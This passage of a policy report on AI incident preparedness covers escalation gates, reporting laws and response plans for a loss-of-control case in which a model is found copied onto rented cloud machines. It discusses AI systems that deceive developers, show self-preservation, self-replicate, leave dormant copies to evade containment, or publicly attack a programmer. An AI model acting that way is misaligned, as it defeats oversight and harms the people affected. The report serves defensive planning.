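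A second problem is that measures for companies can crowd out measures for everyone else. Most of MIT's sources address organisations that build or deploy the most advanced AI, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that regulators, buyers, users and affected communities get less attention. Even the laws among the sources mostly set requirements for companies. A minister who read only this catalogue might conclude that the government's job was to make developers behave well, and overlook measures for other organisations, such as hospitals.

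The measures also focus far more on prevention than on response and recovery. Only 60 of the 831 measures (7%) cover incident response, even if incident reporting is counted as part of it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes a similar imbalance in AI safety as a whole, where discussion has concentrated almost entirely on prevention and alignment. Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks* reports a similar imbalance in funding.

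This imbalance could be partly justified, because fixing a flaw before an attack is usually much cheaper than rebuilding a hospital's records afterwards, and some catastrophes would leave nothing to recover. But the 7% depends on which 13 documents the researchers read, not on a weighing of costs and benefits, so it isn't evidence of how a government should divide its budget.

### A format for each entry

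Planners can avoid some of these mistakes by recording the same eight things about every measure:

- **Harm addressed.** Name a specific harm, such as patients going untreated because their records are locked. Many of the measures that MIT collected don't specify a risk at all.
- **Who acts.** Name a type of organisation that could carry out the measure. If two must act together, list both.
- **Stage.** Say whether the measure belongs to prevention, mitigation, preparedness, response or recovery.
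- **Evidence.** Say whether the measure has worked in a real AI incident, in a similar emergency without AI, or only in an exercise, or whether experts merely expect it to work. The MIT AI Risk Initiative likewise tells users of its data to keep measures separate from evidence that they are effective.
- **Cost.** Include staff and regular testing as well as equipment, and say who pays.
- **Lead time.** Give two figures, one for setting the measure up and one for using it. A power that takes minutes to use may take two years to get through parliament.
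- **Side effects.** Say who could be harmed and whether they were in danger to begin with. Containing a runaway AI could mean restricting or shutting down critical infrastructure, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes that the public cannot tell whether existing plans would cope with this on a national scale.
- **Present owner.** Name the office that is responsible today. If there isn't one, write "none".

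The health ministry of country C, where some of the attacked hospitals are, might write the two entries below. The costs and times are invented planning assumptions.

| Field | Suspend the attackers' access to the model | Restore records from offline backups |
|---|---|---|
| Harm addressed | The agent keeps breaking into more hospitals | Patients go untreated because doctors cannot see their records |
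| Who acts | The model's developer, in country A | Each hospital's IT team |
| Stage | Response | Recovery |
| Evidence | A developer has blocked AI-aided attacks before; no effect on an open-weight model | Established practice against ordinary cyberattacks; little evidence for AI-aided ones |
| Cost | Low: staff to maintain contacts and verify requests | Moderate: storage, staff time and yearly tests at every hospital |
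| Lead time | A month to agree a procedure; an hour to use | Six months to set up; 12 hours per hospital to use |
| Side effects | Innocent customers lose access if the developer picks the wrong account | Hospitals lose anything entered since the last backup; an infected backup could restart the attack |
| Present owner | The developer's security team; nobody in C is responsible for calling it | Hospital IT managers; nobody checks restoration times nationally |

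The evidence for the first entry is a case that Casper and colleagues describe. In September 2025, the AI company Anthropic detected and blocked an attempt to automate cyberattacks with its Claude models. Casper and colleagues also estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Planners should set a date to review this entry, because within a year the same criminals might be able to download a model as capable as the closed one they use today, which would make the response much less useful.

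### Finding the gaps

The ministry can now compare its entries with the list of response capabilities it needs.

| Required capability | Matching entry | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off the attackers' rented model within two hours | Suspend access | Someone in C with the job of contacting the developer |
| Stop the rented machines in country B within two hours of a verified request | None | A measure, a legal power and an agreement with B |
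| Restore every hospital's records within 48 hours | Offline backups | Possibly enough staff |
| Treat patients safely until the records return | None | Unknown |

The most worrying gap concerns the machines in country B, especially if the agent runs on an open-weight model. The larger catalogues don't help C's ministry much, because neither gives it a way to get a company in another country to act within two hours. MIT's examples of emergency shutdown are written for organisations that run AI systems, and Casper and colleagues treat cloud monitoring mainly as a research topic.

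The gap in patient care may not be real, because many hospitals already have paper procedures for when their computers fail. The ministry might have missed these because it searched only documents about AI. Before paying for a new measure, planners should ask people who deal with similar emergencies every year whether one already exists.

A matching entry can also hide a shortage. Suppose C has 30 affected hospitals and five specialist teams working around the clock, each of which needs 12 hours to restore one hospital. The work would take:

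30 × 12 ÷ 5 = 72 hours

Every hospital has its backups, but the country misses its 48-hour target by a day. It would need eight teams to meet the target, and more if the same specialists also have to keep the agent out of hospitals it hasn't reached yet.

Measures can also depend on services that the planner doesn't control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of Hurricane Sandy, which hit New York in 2012. The airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because road and rail disruption kept airline staff from getting to work. C's ministry should therefore ask what each entry relies on, starting with whether its specialists could reach the hospitals and log in if the attack also took down the phone network.

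## Deciding when an incident needs an international response

Country C's health ministry can't stop the rented machines in country B without help from abroad, so it has to decide when to ask. Other governments will stop answering if it calls about every computer fault, but if it waits until it is certain, the agent may already be inside their hospitals. Setting a trigger in advance settles part of this decision, so a duty officer doesn't have to work it out from scratch during an incident.

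In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) propose a flowchart for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. They tried it on ten incidents and compared it with the reporting rules in existing laws.

### How the eight gates work

An assessor checks the incident against eight criteria, or gates, and reaches one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate. "Alert" means that other countries should get a warning, or that the affected country may need support. "Discard" means that no international response is necessary, though national authorities may still have a lot of work to do.

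| Gate | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was AI a causal factor? | Continue | Discard |
| 2 | Is the system in scope? | Continue | Discard |
| 3 | Has one of three especially dangerous things happened? | Escalate | Continue |
| 4 | Is the incident part of a pattern? | Assess the cluster as a whole | Assess the incident alone |
| 5a | Has a recognised kind of harm occurred? | Go to 5b | Go to 6 |
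| 5b | Is the harm severe or catastrophic? | Escalate | Continue |
| 6 | Does the harm's spread call for international coordination? | Escalate, or alert in milder cases | Continue |
| 7 | Does permanent harm have consequences in other countries? | Escalate | Continue |
| 8 | Did a near miss expose a weakness that others may share? | Alert | Discard |

Gate 3 can open before anyone is hurt. It opens if an AI system has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone has stolen the weights (the learned parameters) of a dangerous model and nobody has confirmed containment, or if the developer cannot confirm that it can correct a system or shut it down. In such cases there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results. The third condition needs tighter wording because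 a developer can never switch off the copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. An assessor who applied the condition literally would escalate every minor fraud that used such a model.

At gate 4, the assessor looks for earlier incidents with the same root cause. They might share a technical component (within about 30 days), a setting or group of users (60 days), or a type of behaviour that appears in different models (90 days). The windows differ because patterns that span several companies take longer to notice.

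Gate 5b uses a five-level severity scale, and harm at Level 4 or 5 in any one category is enough to meet it. Gomez and colleagues escalate all such harm in their flowchart, but in their short summary they also require it to spread across borders. The difference matters for a severe accident that stays within one country, where foreign governments may have nothing to contribute.

Gate 6 escalates any incident with confirmed harm in two or more countries. For other incidents, the assessor asks whether the harm is still spreading, whether it could cross a border, and whether containing it requires action abroad. The hospital attack passes this test at hour 10, when someone traces the agent to machines in country B and containment clearly requires action there. The attack is therefore escalated ten hours before the agent breaks into a second country's hospitals.

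For gate 7, the assessor considers four kinds of recovery in turn: halting the process, regaining control of the system, restoring its earlier technical state, and restoring society. For each, the assessor estimates the share of the damage that nobody can undo, as a number from 0 to 1. Early on, the assessor uses the highest value consistent with the first reports. This follows an argument from environmental economics that, when harm may be permanent, it is worth giving something up to keep options open until better information arrives.

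### What happened in the test

| Incident | Outcome | Deciding gate |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers use Claude for espionage | Escalate | 5b, severity |
| Grok users mass-produce sexual deepfakes | Escalate | 6, spread |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, leaves its database exposed | Alert | 8, near miss |
| Chatbots contribute to psychological harm | Escalate | 6, spread |
| An AI agent publicly attacks a programmer who rejected its code | Alert | 8, near miss |
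| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | 1, no confirmed AI role |
| Israeli military uses AI to choose targets | Discard | 2, out of scope |
| OpenAI does not alert police before a school shooting in Canada | Discard | 1, AI not a cause |
| Russian military intelligence runs an influence campaign | Escalate | 5b, severity |
| A linked Russian network plants disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate | 5b, severity |

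Five of the ten incidents were escalated, two led to alerts and three were discarded. The last two escalations overlap because the planted disinformation was part of the wider Russian campaign, so the test contains only four separate examples of escalation.

The military case would have been the most severe of the ten. Gomez and colleagues put it at Level 5, based on reports of mass civilian casualties, though the Israeli military disputes how the reports describe its use of the systems. Gomez and colleagues say their framework excludes no field of use, but they discard this case because existing laws exclude military AI. They suggest that assessors could refer such incidents to another body.

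In the Canadian case, OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's violent conversations with ChatGPT. The company closed the account but didn't contact the police, because the conversations didn't meet its internal threshold for a credible and imminent threat. Gate 1 excluded the case because the AI had not helped to cause the shooting. This is consistent with the rules, but it means the framework doesn't cover a company's failure to pass on a warning.

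### The deepfakes

In January 2026, thousands of people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexual images of real people without their consent. At the peak, Grok produced about 6,700 images an hour. Nearly 10% of the content that the research group AI Forensics recovered depicted minors.

Suppose an assessor considers one image of one woman. AI plainly caused the harm, but none of gate 3's conditions applies. The harm is at Level 2 or 3, and it may never meet the test at gate 6 if the woman and the person who made the image live in the same country. The harm is permanent because nobody can withdraw the image, but it has no obvious consequences for other countries. The incident was not a near miss either. The assessor therefore discards it and does the same with the next image.

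Gate 4 changes the result because the images came from the same model within a few weeks, so the assessor treats them as a cluster. The cluster still scores only Level 3, though in several categories at once, so it gets past the severity gate without being escalated. At gate 6, the assessor finds that regulators are investigating in 12 jurisdictions and escalates the cluster.

In a second account, Gomez and colleagues say the severity gate caught the cluster. Their step-by-step record contradicts this, and they concede elsewhere that the gate is "essentially non-functional" for psychological harm and manipulation. The scale gives no extra weight to harm that is substantial in several categories, and it treats images of children the same as images of adults. Gate 6 happened to make up for both problems.

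Escalating would not have guaranteed a good response. Just Security calls the Grok affair an "easy case", because no country protects child sexual abuse material, and argues that the global response failed anyway. The EU has since banned AI systems that generate such material or make intimate images of people without their consent. The ban took effect about eleven months after the images appeared, on 2 December 2026 according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator.

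### The ricin plot

In November 2025, Indian authorities made arrests in Gujarat and disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. They seized chemicals for making it and evidence that someone had scouted possible targets. The accused was a doctor who already knew some toxicology, and no public evidence showed that AI had helped.

Gomez and colleagues therefore discard the plot at gate 1. They also tried a variation in which investigators confirm that an AI system helped to make the ricin. The case then passes gate 1 and escalates immediately at gate 3, even though nobody has been poisoned. The outcome depends on whether an AI system helped, which only the investigators or the AI company could establish.

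Discarding the plot also seems to break the framework's rules. Under gate 1, an assessor who has low confidence about AI's role should keep the incident provisionally and look for more evidence. "Unconfirmed" surely means low confidence here. Gomez and colleagues ask whether the gate needs a "hold for investigation" status, and it should have one for a suspected weapon of mass destruction. Asking a company to preserve its logs for a month does little harm compared with discovering later that it deleted them.

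### Four faults in existing triggers

Gomez and colleagues found four faults in how existing rules detect incidents, and their own framework shares the last one.

The first is waiting for confirmed harm. If thieves copy a model's weights, the developer may know within hours, but it probably won't see how they use them. If the law requires a report only after a death or injury, the developer has no duty to report the theft while others could still act. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) identifies seven basic design choices, one of which is how far a risk must have developed before anyone has to report it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives early warning as an aim of the EU's reporting duty, but the definition of a reportable incident mostly requires harm to have occurred.

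The second fault, as the deepfakes show, is judging incidents one at a time. A developer can spot repeated failures of its own model, but only a central body that receives reports from several companies could see the same behaviour across all of them. Even those reports would not have exposed the Russian campaign, which intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors pieced together. Some of the links emerged months or years later, after a 90-day window would have closed.

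Third, some thresholds are impossible to measure in an emergency. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", which an engineer looking at a dashboard can't judge the way a court can. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, suggest walking through real incidents to find terms that can't be measured and agreeing on measurable substitutes beforehand. Numerical thresholds can also be set too high. California's law defines catastrophic risk as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which leaves out a data breach that causes documented distress to 10,000 people.

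The fourth fault is treating continuous harm as a single event. OpenAI reported in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figure doesn't show how many of them ChatGPT harmed, but if chatbots do make some people worse, the harm has no clear beginning or end and happens wherever people use them, so the answer at gate 6 is always yes. People would soon ignore a permanent emergency, but if the harm were dismissed as normal, they wouldn't notice it getting worse.

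### Watching for abnormal change

Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring continuous harms from AI against a baseline and reporting any abnormal change in how common a harm is, how severe it is or whom it affects. Banks monitor fraud, which is also continuous, in a similar way. They compare losses with a baseline and raise the alarm when the losses exceed an agreed tolerance.

This would take three steps. Companies and regulators would first agree on what to count, because OpenAI's signs of psychosis and Anthropic's measure of "disempowerment" (which includes distorted beliefs about reality) describe different things. Companies would then measure continuously, instead of publishing occasional snapshots as they do now. Sensible tolerances could be set only after both of these steps.

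The choice of baseline needs care. In an invented example, a chatbot has 100 million weekly users, and 0.07% of them, or 70,000 people, show signs of a mental health crisis. The company must report if the rate rises more than 25% above its level four weeks earlier. If the rate grows by 2% a week, then:

- after four weeks it has grown by 1.02^4 − 1, or about 8%, so nothing happens
- after a year it has reached 1.02^52, or about 2.8 times its original level, and still nothing has happened

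A baseline fixed on a set date would solve this. Regulators should track the number of people showing signs of crisis as well as the rate, because if the chatbot's audience doubled, another 70,000 people would show such signs with no change in the rate. If 0.07% is already too high, an alarm that responds only to changes will not detect the problem. Someone has to decide what level is acceptable, and at present each company effectively decides for itself.

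### What the laws require

The main AI laws have different triggers and deadlines:

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days in general; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | General start date of 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems |
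| EU AI Act, Article 55, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, which the Act defines in the same way | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Applies; not part of the postponement |
| California's SB 53, for frontier models | Harm from a catastrophic risk; stolen weights or loss of control that leads to death or injury; a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force |
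| New York's RAISE Act, for large developers of frontier models | Safety incidents | 72 hours | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules for standalone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into products start on 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

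*Digital Omnibus AI* (SRD Rechtsanwälte, 2026) gives the Act's general start date as still 2 August 2026, and *Article 73* (Future of Life Institute) gives the same date for the reporting duty. On paper, then, providers of high-risk systems already have to report, although most of the rules for those systems don't yet apply. It is unclear how much this requires of them in practice, and a planner shouldn't count on many reports before December 2027.

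Article 55 matters more for frontier AI. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and notes that the European Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. The details are in a voluntary code of practice, which allows a report when the model was only reasonably likely to have caused the harm and sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious security breaches, such as the theft of model weights. These provisions partly address the complaint about waiting for confirmed harm.

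California's law handles stolen weights less well, because the theft counts only if it leads to harm. Its one real early-warning trigger is the clause on models that deceive their developers. The 50-casualty threshold doesn't apply when the cause is stolen weights or loss of control, where a single injury is enough. But if criminals rent the model for the hospital attack, the attack involves neither, so it would probably have to hurt more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage before the developer had to report it.

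These deadlines are also too slow for an attack that closes hospitals in three countries within two days, although a report on day 15 would still help investigators and perhaps the next victim. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence of mandatory international escalation rules specific to AI, so even a prompt report to one government may not reach the others in time.

### Older rules in health and finance

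Gate 3 uses an idea from the World Health Organization's (WHO) International Health Regulations, under which some diseases always require notification. A country that finds a single case of smallpox, SARS, wild poliovirus or a new type of influenza in humans must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing it, however mild the case appears.

The comparison is encouraging but imperfect. A laboratory test can confirm smallpox, but experts may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer amounted to "expert-level" help with a weapon. The company that sees the answer first also has commercial reasons to decide that the help fell short of that level. Gomez and colleagues regard this as an argument for mandatory reporting.

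The 196 countries party to the WHO's regulations also report every year on 15 capacities, including surveillance and response. Gate 6 depends on whether the affected country can cope alone, but no equivalent record of countries' capacities exists for AI, and officials can hardly compile one during an emergency.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) offers a model for measurable thresholds. For computer failures at financial firms, they include:

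- more than 10% of users, or more than 100,000 clients, affected
- more than 24 hours of disruption
- two or more EU countries affected
- more than €100,000 in costs

A firm must apply the thresholds and also judge whether the failure hit a critical service. It must add up failures with the same root cause over six months, so it cannot avoid reporting by treating each one as minor. Once a firm classifies an incident as major, it has four hours to send a first notification.

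AI regulators could copy the format fairly easily, but they would have to work out their own numbers. A bank knows how many clients it has and when their payments stopped, while an AI developer often doesn't know who was hurt by something its model wrote. Thresholds based on what developers can observe, such as the number of accounts making the same dangerous request, would be more practical.

### Companies' if-then commitments

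Some triggers take effect before any incident. Under an "if-then commitment", a developer promises to take stated safety or security measures if its model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability. For example, if tests show that a model can break into well-defended networks by itself, the developer might offer it only to customers whose identities it has checked. Mengesha and colleagues compare the tests to tripwires. Because the promise sets the response in advance, nobody has to predict when a model will become dangerous.

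In the hospital case, such a promise might have stopped the criminals from renting the model. But they could have gone to a rival developer with a higher threshold, and Mengesha and colleagues note that published thresholds differ substantially between developers. Outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. A developer losing customers to a faster competitor also has a strong incentive to interpret an ambiguous test result in its own favour, and Mengesha and colleagues think developers tend to give in to commercial pressure unless governments verify and enforce their promises.

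These commitments mostly cover what the company will do. A government needs to decide its own response well before a model crosses the threshold, and to name an official with the legal power and staff to carry it out. It would also help if the company's measures included telling the government.

### False alarms and missed events

A trigger that catches more real emergencies will usually produce more false alarms. Suppose *p* is the chance that an incident is a real emergency, *L* is the damage that early coordination would avoid if it is, and *c* is the cost of calling everyone together. Escalating is worthwhile on average if:

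*p* × *L* > *c*, which means *p* > *c* / *L*

If a call-out costs £200,000 and early action would save £50 million, governments should escalate whenever *p*, the probability that an international response is needed, is above 0.4%. At exactly 0.4%, 249 out of 250 call-outs would be false alarms. This threshold is right only if officials respond to the 250th call-out as carefully as the first, which is hard to believe.

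The alert outcome helps with this because a short message to other countries' cyber teams takes far fewer resources than a call-out, so it makes sense at a much lower probability. C could send one at hour 2, when it knows only that several hospitals have failed in the same way, and escalate at hour 10.

Gate 6 seems too sensitive, because any confirmed harm in two countries is enough, however small. The OECD's monitor was recording about 6,900 AI incidents and hazards a year in 2026. If 5% of them harmed people in two countries, the gate would trigger an international response almost every day. Requiring at least Level 3 harm would exclude the trivial cases and still include the deepfakes.

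The test can't show how often the framework misjudges incidents. Gomez and colleagues chose incidents to cover different kinds of serious risk, so they included hardly any of the routine incidents that would reveal false alarms. They also had no independent list of right answers to compare with their own. Ten cases is also a very small sample. A framework that misjudged a quarter of all incidents would still get all ten right about 6% of the time.

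Much also depended on the assessors' judgement. They classed the agent's attack on the programmer as a near miss, which led to an alert, although nothing worse had nearly happened. They reasoned sensibly that similar behaviour could become severe if many agents did it, but another team could have interpreted the same gate differently and discarded the case. Gomez and colleagues accept that assessors might disagree, and recommend exercises with people from several kinds of organisation. The exercises should include many minor incidents, and participants should see only what a duty officer would have known at the time.

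## Writing national and company response plans

Once an incident meets a trigger, somebody has to act on it. A response plan settles in advance who that is, what they may order, and who takes over if the job gets too big for them. Planners can't foresee every emergency, but they can answer seven questions before one starts:

| Question | What the planners write down |
|---|---|
| Who detects the problem? | The companies and agencies likely to see it first, and a number they can call at any hour |
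| Who leads? | One office, with a deputy, and the point at which a more senior office takes over |
| Who may order what? | Each order, the law that permits it and the official who can sign it |
| Who needs to know? | Companies, ministries and foreign governments, in the order in which somebody will call them |
| What is on call? | Specialists, equipment and money that the leader can use without asking again |
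| What will the public hear? | A spokesperson, a draft first statement and a rule about what stays secret |
| When does it end? | Conditions for lifting each measure, and who decides that they hold |

Companies need to answer the same questions about their own systems. The *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, lists nine topics for an organisation's policy. It separates the person who makes decisions during an incident from the person accountable for the response. That is sensible, because an engineer may have to cut off a system at night, and the chief executive should answer for the response. In-Q-Tel also recommends writing a short-term containment plan for every AI system before deploying it.

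### A model on rented machines: the first hours

Suppose a developer in country A is still testing a powerful new model. In the middle of the night, a cloud company in country B finds a copy running on machines that a customer has rented. The developer did not put it there and cannot switch it off. (The times and numbers in this example are invented.)

The cloud company's night engineer sees the developer's name in the files and calls the developer's security team. By hour 2 the developer has confirmed that the model is its own. Nobody knows yet whether a thief took it, an employee moved it without permission, or the model copied itself.

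If A's plan gives theft to one agency and loss of control to another, the response will stall here, because officials will have to work out the cause before they know who is in charge. It is better to name one lead agency for both and let it bring in the police. Whatever the cause, the first steps are to keep the logs, look for other copies, and cut the machines off from the network without wiping them, so that investigators can examine them.

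The developer also has to decide whether to tell its government, which the law may not require. California's law, for example, counts loss of control only once it has caused death or injury, and so far nobody has been hurt. Apollo Research (2025), which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, proposed that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and that the agency coordinate containment across government where suitable. The full version, *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), uses a definition of an incident that depends on a "national security case", which the developer prepares before deploying a system. An unreleased model might not have one yet, so a government adopting the proposal would need to extend it to models still being tested.

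By hour 3 the lead agency has everyone on a call and must decide whether to stop the model at once or watch it for a while, which is the hardest decision of the night. In-Q-Tel includes this choice among its nine topics. Watching might lead investigators to other copies or to the thief, but the model might use the time to spread, and nobody on the call can say how likely that is. One workable rule is to isolate the machines by hour 6 unless the lead official signs a decision to keep watching. If nobody can reach her, the cloud company isolates them anyway.

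The cloud company may not need a government order to isolate the machines, since the customer has probably broken its contract. If the company refuses, B must issue an order, because A's agency has no authority over machines there.

By now, too many people know for officials to count on secrecy. The first public statement can be short, covering what has happened, what nobody knows yet, whether people need to do anything, and when the next update will come. It shouldn't explain how investigators are looking for other copies.

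### The first days

On day 2 a second cloud company, this one in A, finds signs that it may also be hosting a copy. It won't search its customers' machines without a legal order, because it has promised them privacy. If A's government has no power to demand the information, the government's lawyers will spend the day looking for one.

On day 3 the search narrows to a cluster of data centres that 2,000 customers share, including a hospital group that stores its appointment records there. The company can't quickly separate the suspect machines, so it offers to switch off the whole cluster, which is too big a decision for a duty officer to make.

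Ross Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* offers a way to choose who should make this decision. It sorts containment measures into three classes, each needing approval from a higher level than the one before. Class 0 covers local measures, up to disrupting a single data centre. Class 1 covers serious restrictions on critical infrastructure, such as shutting down cloud regions or parts of a network. Class 2 covers an emergency shutdown of infrastructure such as power, which could cut off food, water and medical care for billions of people. Isolating the machines in B was a Class 0 measure, but switching off the cluster is Class 1, so a minister should decide, after asking how the hospitals would manage without their appointments.

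A long response will exhaust the first team, so the agency needs enough people to work in shifts. Filling one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, so six posts need about 25 people. If the agency has only eight people who understand the problem, the plan has to name the companies, universities or allies that will lend the rest.

### Deciding that it is over

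Gruetzemacher treats eliminating the threat as a separate step after containment, because if officials lift the restrictions while a working copy of the model survives, they will have to contain it again. A model working against its operators might leave dormant copies on ordinary people's devices and restart when the restrictions end.

This makes it hard to know when to stop looking. Suppose officials think there is a 30% chance that a copy is still hidden, and that each week's search would find it half the time. After four weeks without finding anything, the chance that a hidden copy exists is:

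(0.3 × 0.5^4) ÷ (0.3 × 0.5^4 + 0.7) ≈ 2.6%

If each week's search has only a 10% chance of finding a copy, the chance that one remains is 22%. If the search cannot find copies at all, that chance stays at 30% however long officials wait. A rule such as "end the response after 30 quiet days" is therefore too simple. Planners also need someone to test the search, perhaps by hiding a harmless file and timing how long searchers take to find it.

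The developer knows the most about the model but also wants to get back to work, so somebody independent should confirm that the conditions for ending the response have been met. Service can resume first for the hospitals' appointments, under supervision, and later for the other customers. Meanwhile, the government has to settle claims from businesses that lost money, and the lead agency has to write down what went wrong while people still remember.

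### What the planning studies recommend

The main studies of this kind of emergency make different recommendations because they start from different gaps in preparedness. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) start with detection. They found no common framework for recognising loss of control and no clear threshold for starting an emergency response. They want governments and developers to agree on a definition and on criteria for detection. They recommend that developers then set up and practise escalation procedures, and that governments protect employees who raise concerns and consider making incident reporting compulsory.

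As evidence of the danger, the RAND report cites research in which advanced models showed signs of deception, self-preservation and the ability to replicate. These are warning signs rather than records of emergencies, so they are stronger evidence for the need to prepare than for any particular procedure. Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. In the worked case, this is a reason for a short time limit on watching.

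The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* supplies some of the missing thresholds with a scale of warning levels. At level 0 nobody has seen signs of loss of control, and at level 1 the signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same sign. The case of the model on rented machines would be at least level 2. A government could use such a scale to decide how many people to keep on call.

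A September 2025 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded that the UK government lacked the legal powers to intervene in an AI crisis and relied too much on companies' voluntary promises, which it called "imperfect and fragile". According to *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Gevao's summary from the law firm Burges Salmon, the Centre wants the government to be able to demand information from AI companies in a crisis, tell them what to do and, if necessary, limit who can use their models. It also wants compulsory reporting of serious incidents, regular tests that include the leading companies, and a published national AI security strategy. The Centre modelled its framework on Britain's approach to biological security and drew on the experience of Covid-19. The comparison supports planning for unlikely disasters, but it can't show that a government order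 would reach an AI company in time.

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked how the US federal government could better detect and prepare for urgent AI threats to national security. They examined three plausible scenarios, including loss of control, and borrowed methods from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning. Their study is now mainly useful as history because it predates California's and New York's reporting laws. But the method is still useful, because planners can rerun the scenarios with today's powers and agencies.

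Gruetzemacher addresses what to do after a loss of control is detected. Building on a classification by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, he distinguishes accidental cases, such as AI systems interacting too fast for people to intervene, from adversarial ones, in which a system works against human control. For accidents he recommends circuit breakers that cut systems off automatically and are easy to reset, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices plunge. A breaker that fails should leave the system disconnected. For adversarial cases he recommends measures that officials authorise one by one and keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

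His framework is conceptual and relies on analogies with markets, power grids, nuclear reactors and nuclear strategy. The stock market comparison is only partly convincing, because an exchange can measure a fall in prices exactly and reopen the next morning, whereas nobody has agreed on what measurement should trigger a circuit breaker for AI. The framework also leaves out detection and verification. In the first hours of the worked case, officials can't tell whether they face an accident, an adversarial model or a thief, so they would have to start with measures that suit all three.

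Gruetzemacher's main addition is the argument that leaders will be more willing to approve a drastic shutdown if the country has already protected its food, medicine and power supplies from the disruption it would cause. On this view, a health ministry that teaches hospitals to work offline also makes it easier to contain a runaway model.

### What China, the United States and Britain have in place

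China has gone furthest in including AI in its general emergency system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as matters for "mass monitoring and prevention". In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines for emergencies in generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and set out what providers should do in four phases: preparing, watching for early signs, responding and rebuilding.

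The guidelines aren't binding, but Chinese law requires many public AI services to register and pass a security assessment before launch. Zhang and colleagues judge that China's rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes. Rules for services are also a poor fit for the worked case, because the developer hasn't launched the model yet.

Zhang and colleagues propose that China require its leading developers to adopt frontier safety policies, which are built on if-then commitments. They compare the requirement to fire-resistant building codes, as opposed to fire escapes. It would fill a gap in the first two phases of the Chinese system but would do little for the third, when an emergency is already under way.

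In the United States, the firmest duties come from the states. Laws in California and New York require developers to publish their safety frameworks and report certain incidents to the state. California's has applied since January 2026, but New York's has not yet taken effect. According to Zhang and colleagues, the country still has no comprehensive federal AI law, although Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have introduced an AI Risk Evaluation Act. In the worked case, a state agency could receive the developer's report, but it would need federal help to deal with the government of B.

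In a crisis, the biggest American decisions would probably go to the president's national security team. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND simulation of this, in which participants in four runs of a "Robot Insurgency" scenario played a committee of the National Security Council and recommended a government response. The exercise was research, not an official plan.

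In late 2026 Britain was developing new powers and plans quickly but had adopted few of them. Most of the activity concerned the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was still before Parliament in October. That month the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced work with the national cyber security centre and AI Security Institute on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. It warned that such an incident could unfold "quicker and wider" than the emergencies that governments are designed to handle. Ministers would also look at how organisations could report near misses. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government proposed an amendment on 19 October to help it learn how AI cyber incidents happen. A consultation and further regulations are to follow, so the details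 will take time even after the bill passes.

| Country | Adopted | Proposed or under way |
|---|---|---|
| China | AI in the national emergency plan; emergency guidelines for AI services; security assessments before launch | Compulsory frontier safety policies, suggested by researchers |
| United States | State laws on safety frameworks and incident reports | Federal bill on evaluating AI risk |
| United Kingdom | General emergency planning; an institute that tests advanced models | Powers over AI systems and suppliers; a response to incidents with AI agents; reporting of near misses |

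None of these adopted measures clearly settles who could order a cloud company to isolate an unreleased model within six hours.

### What company policies leave out

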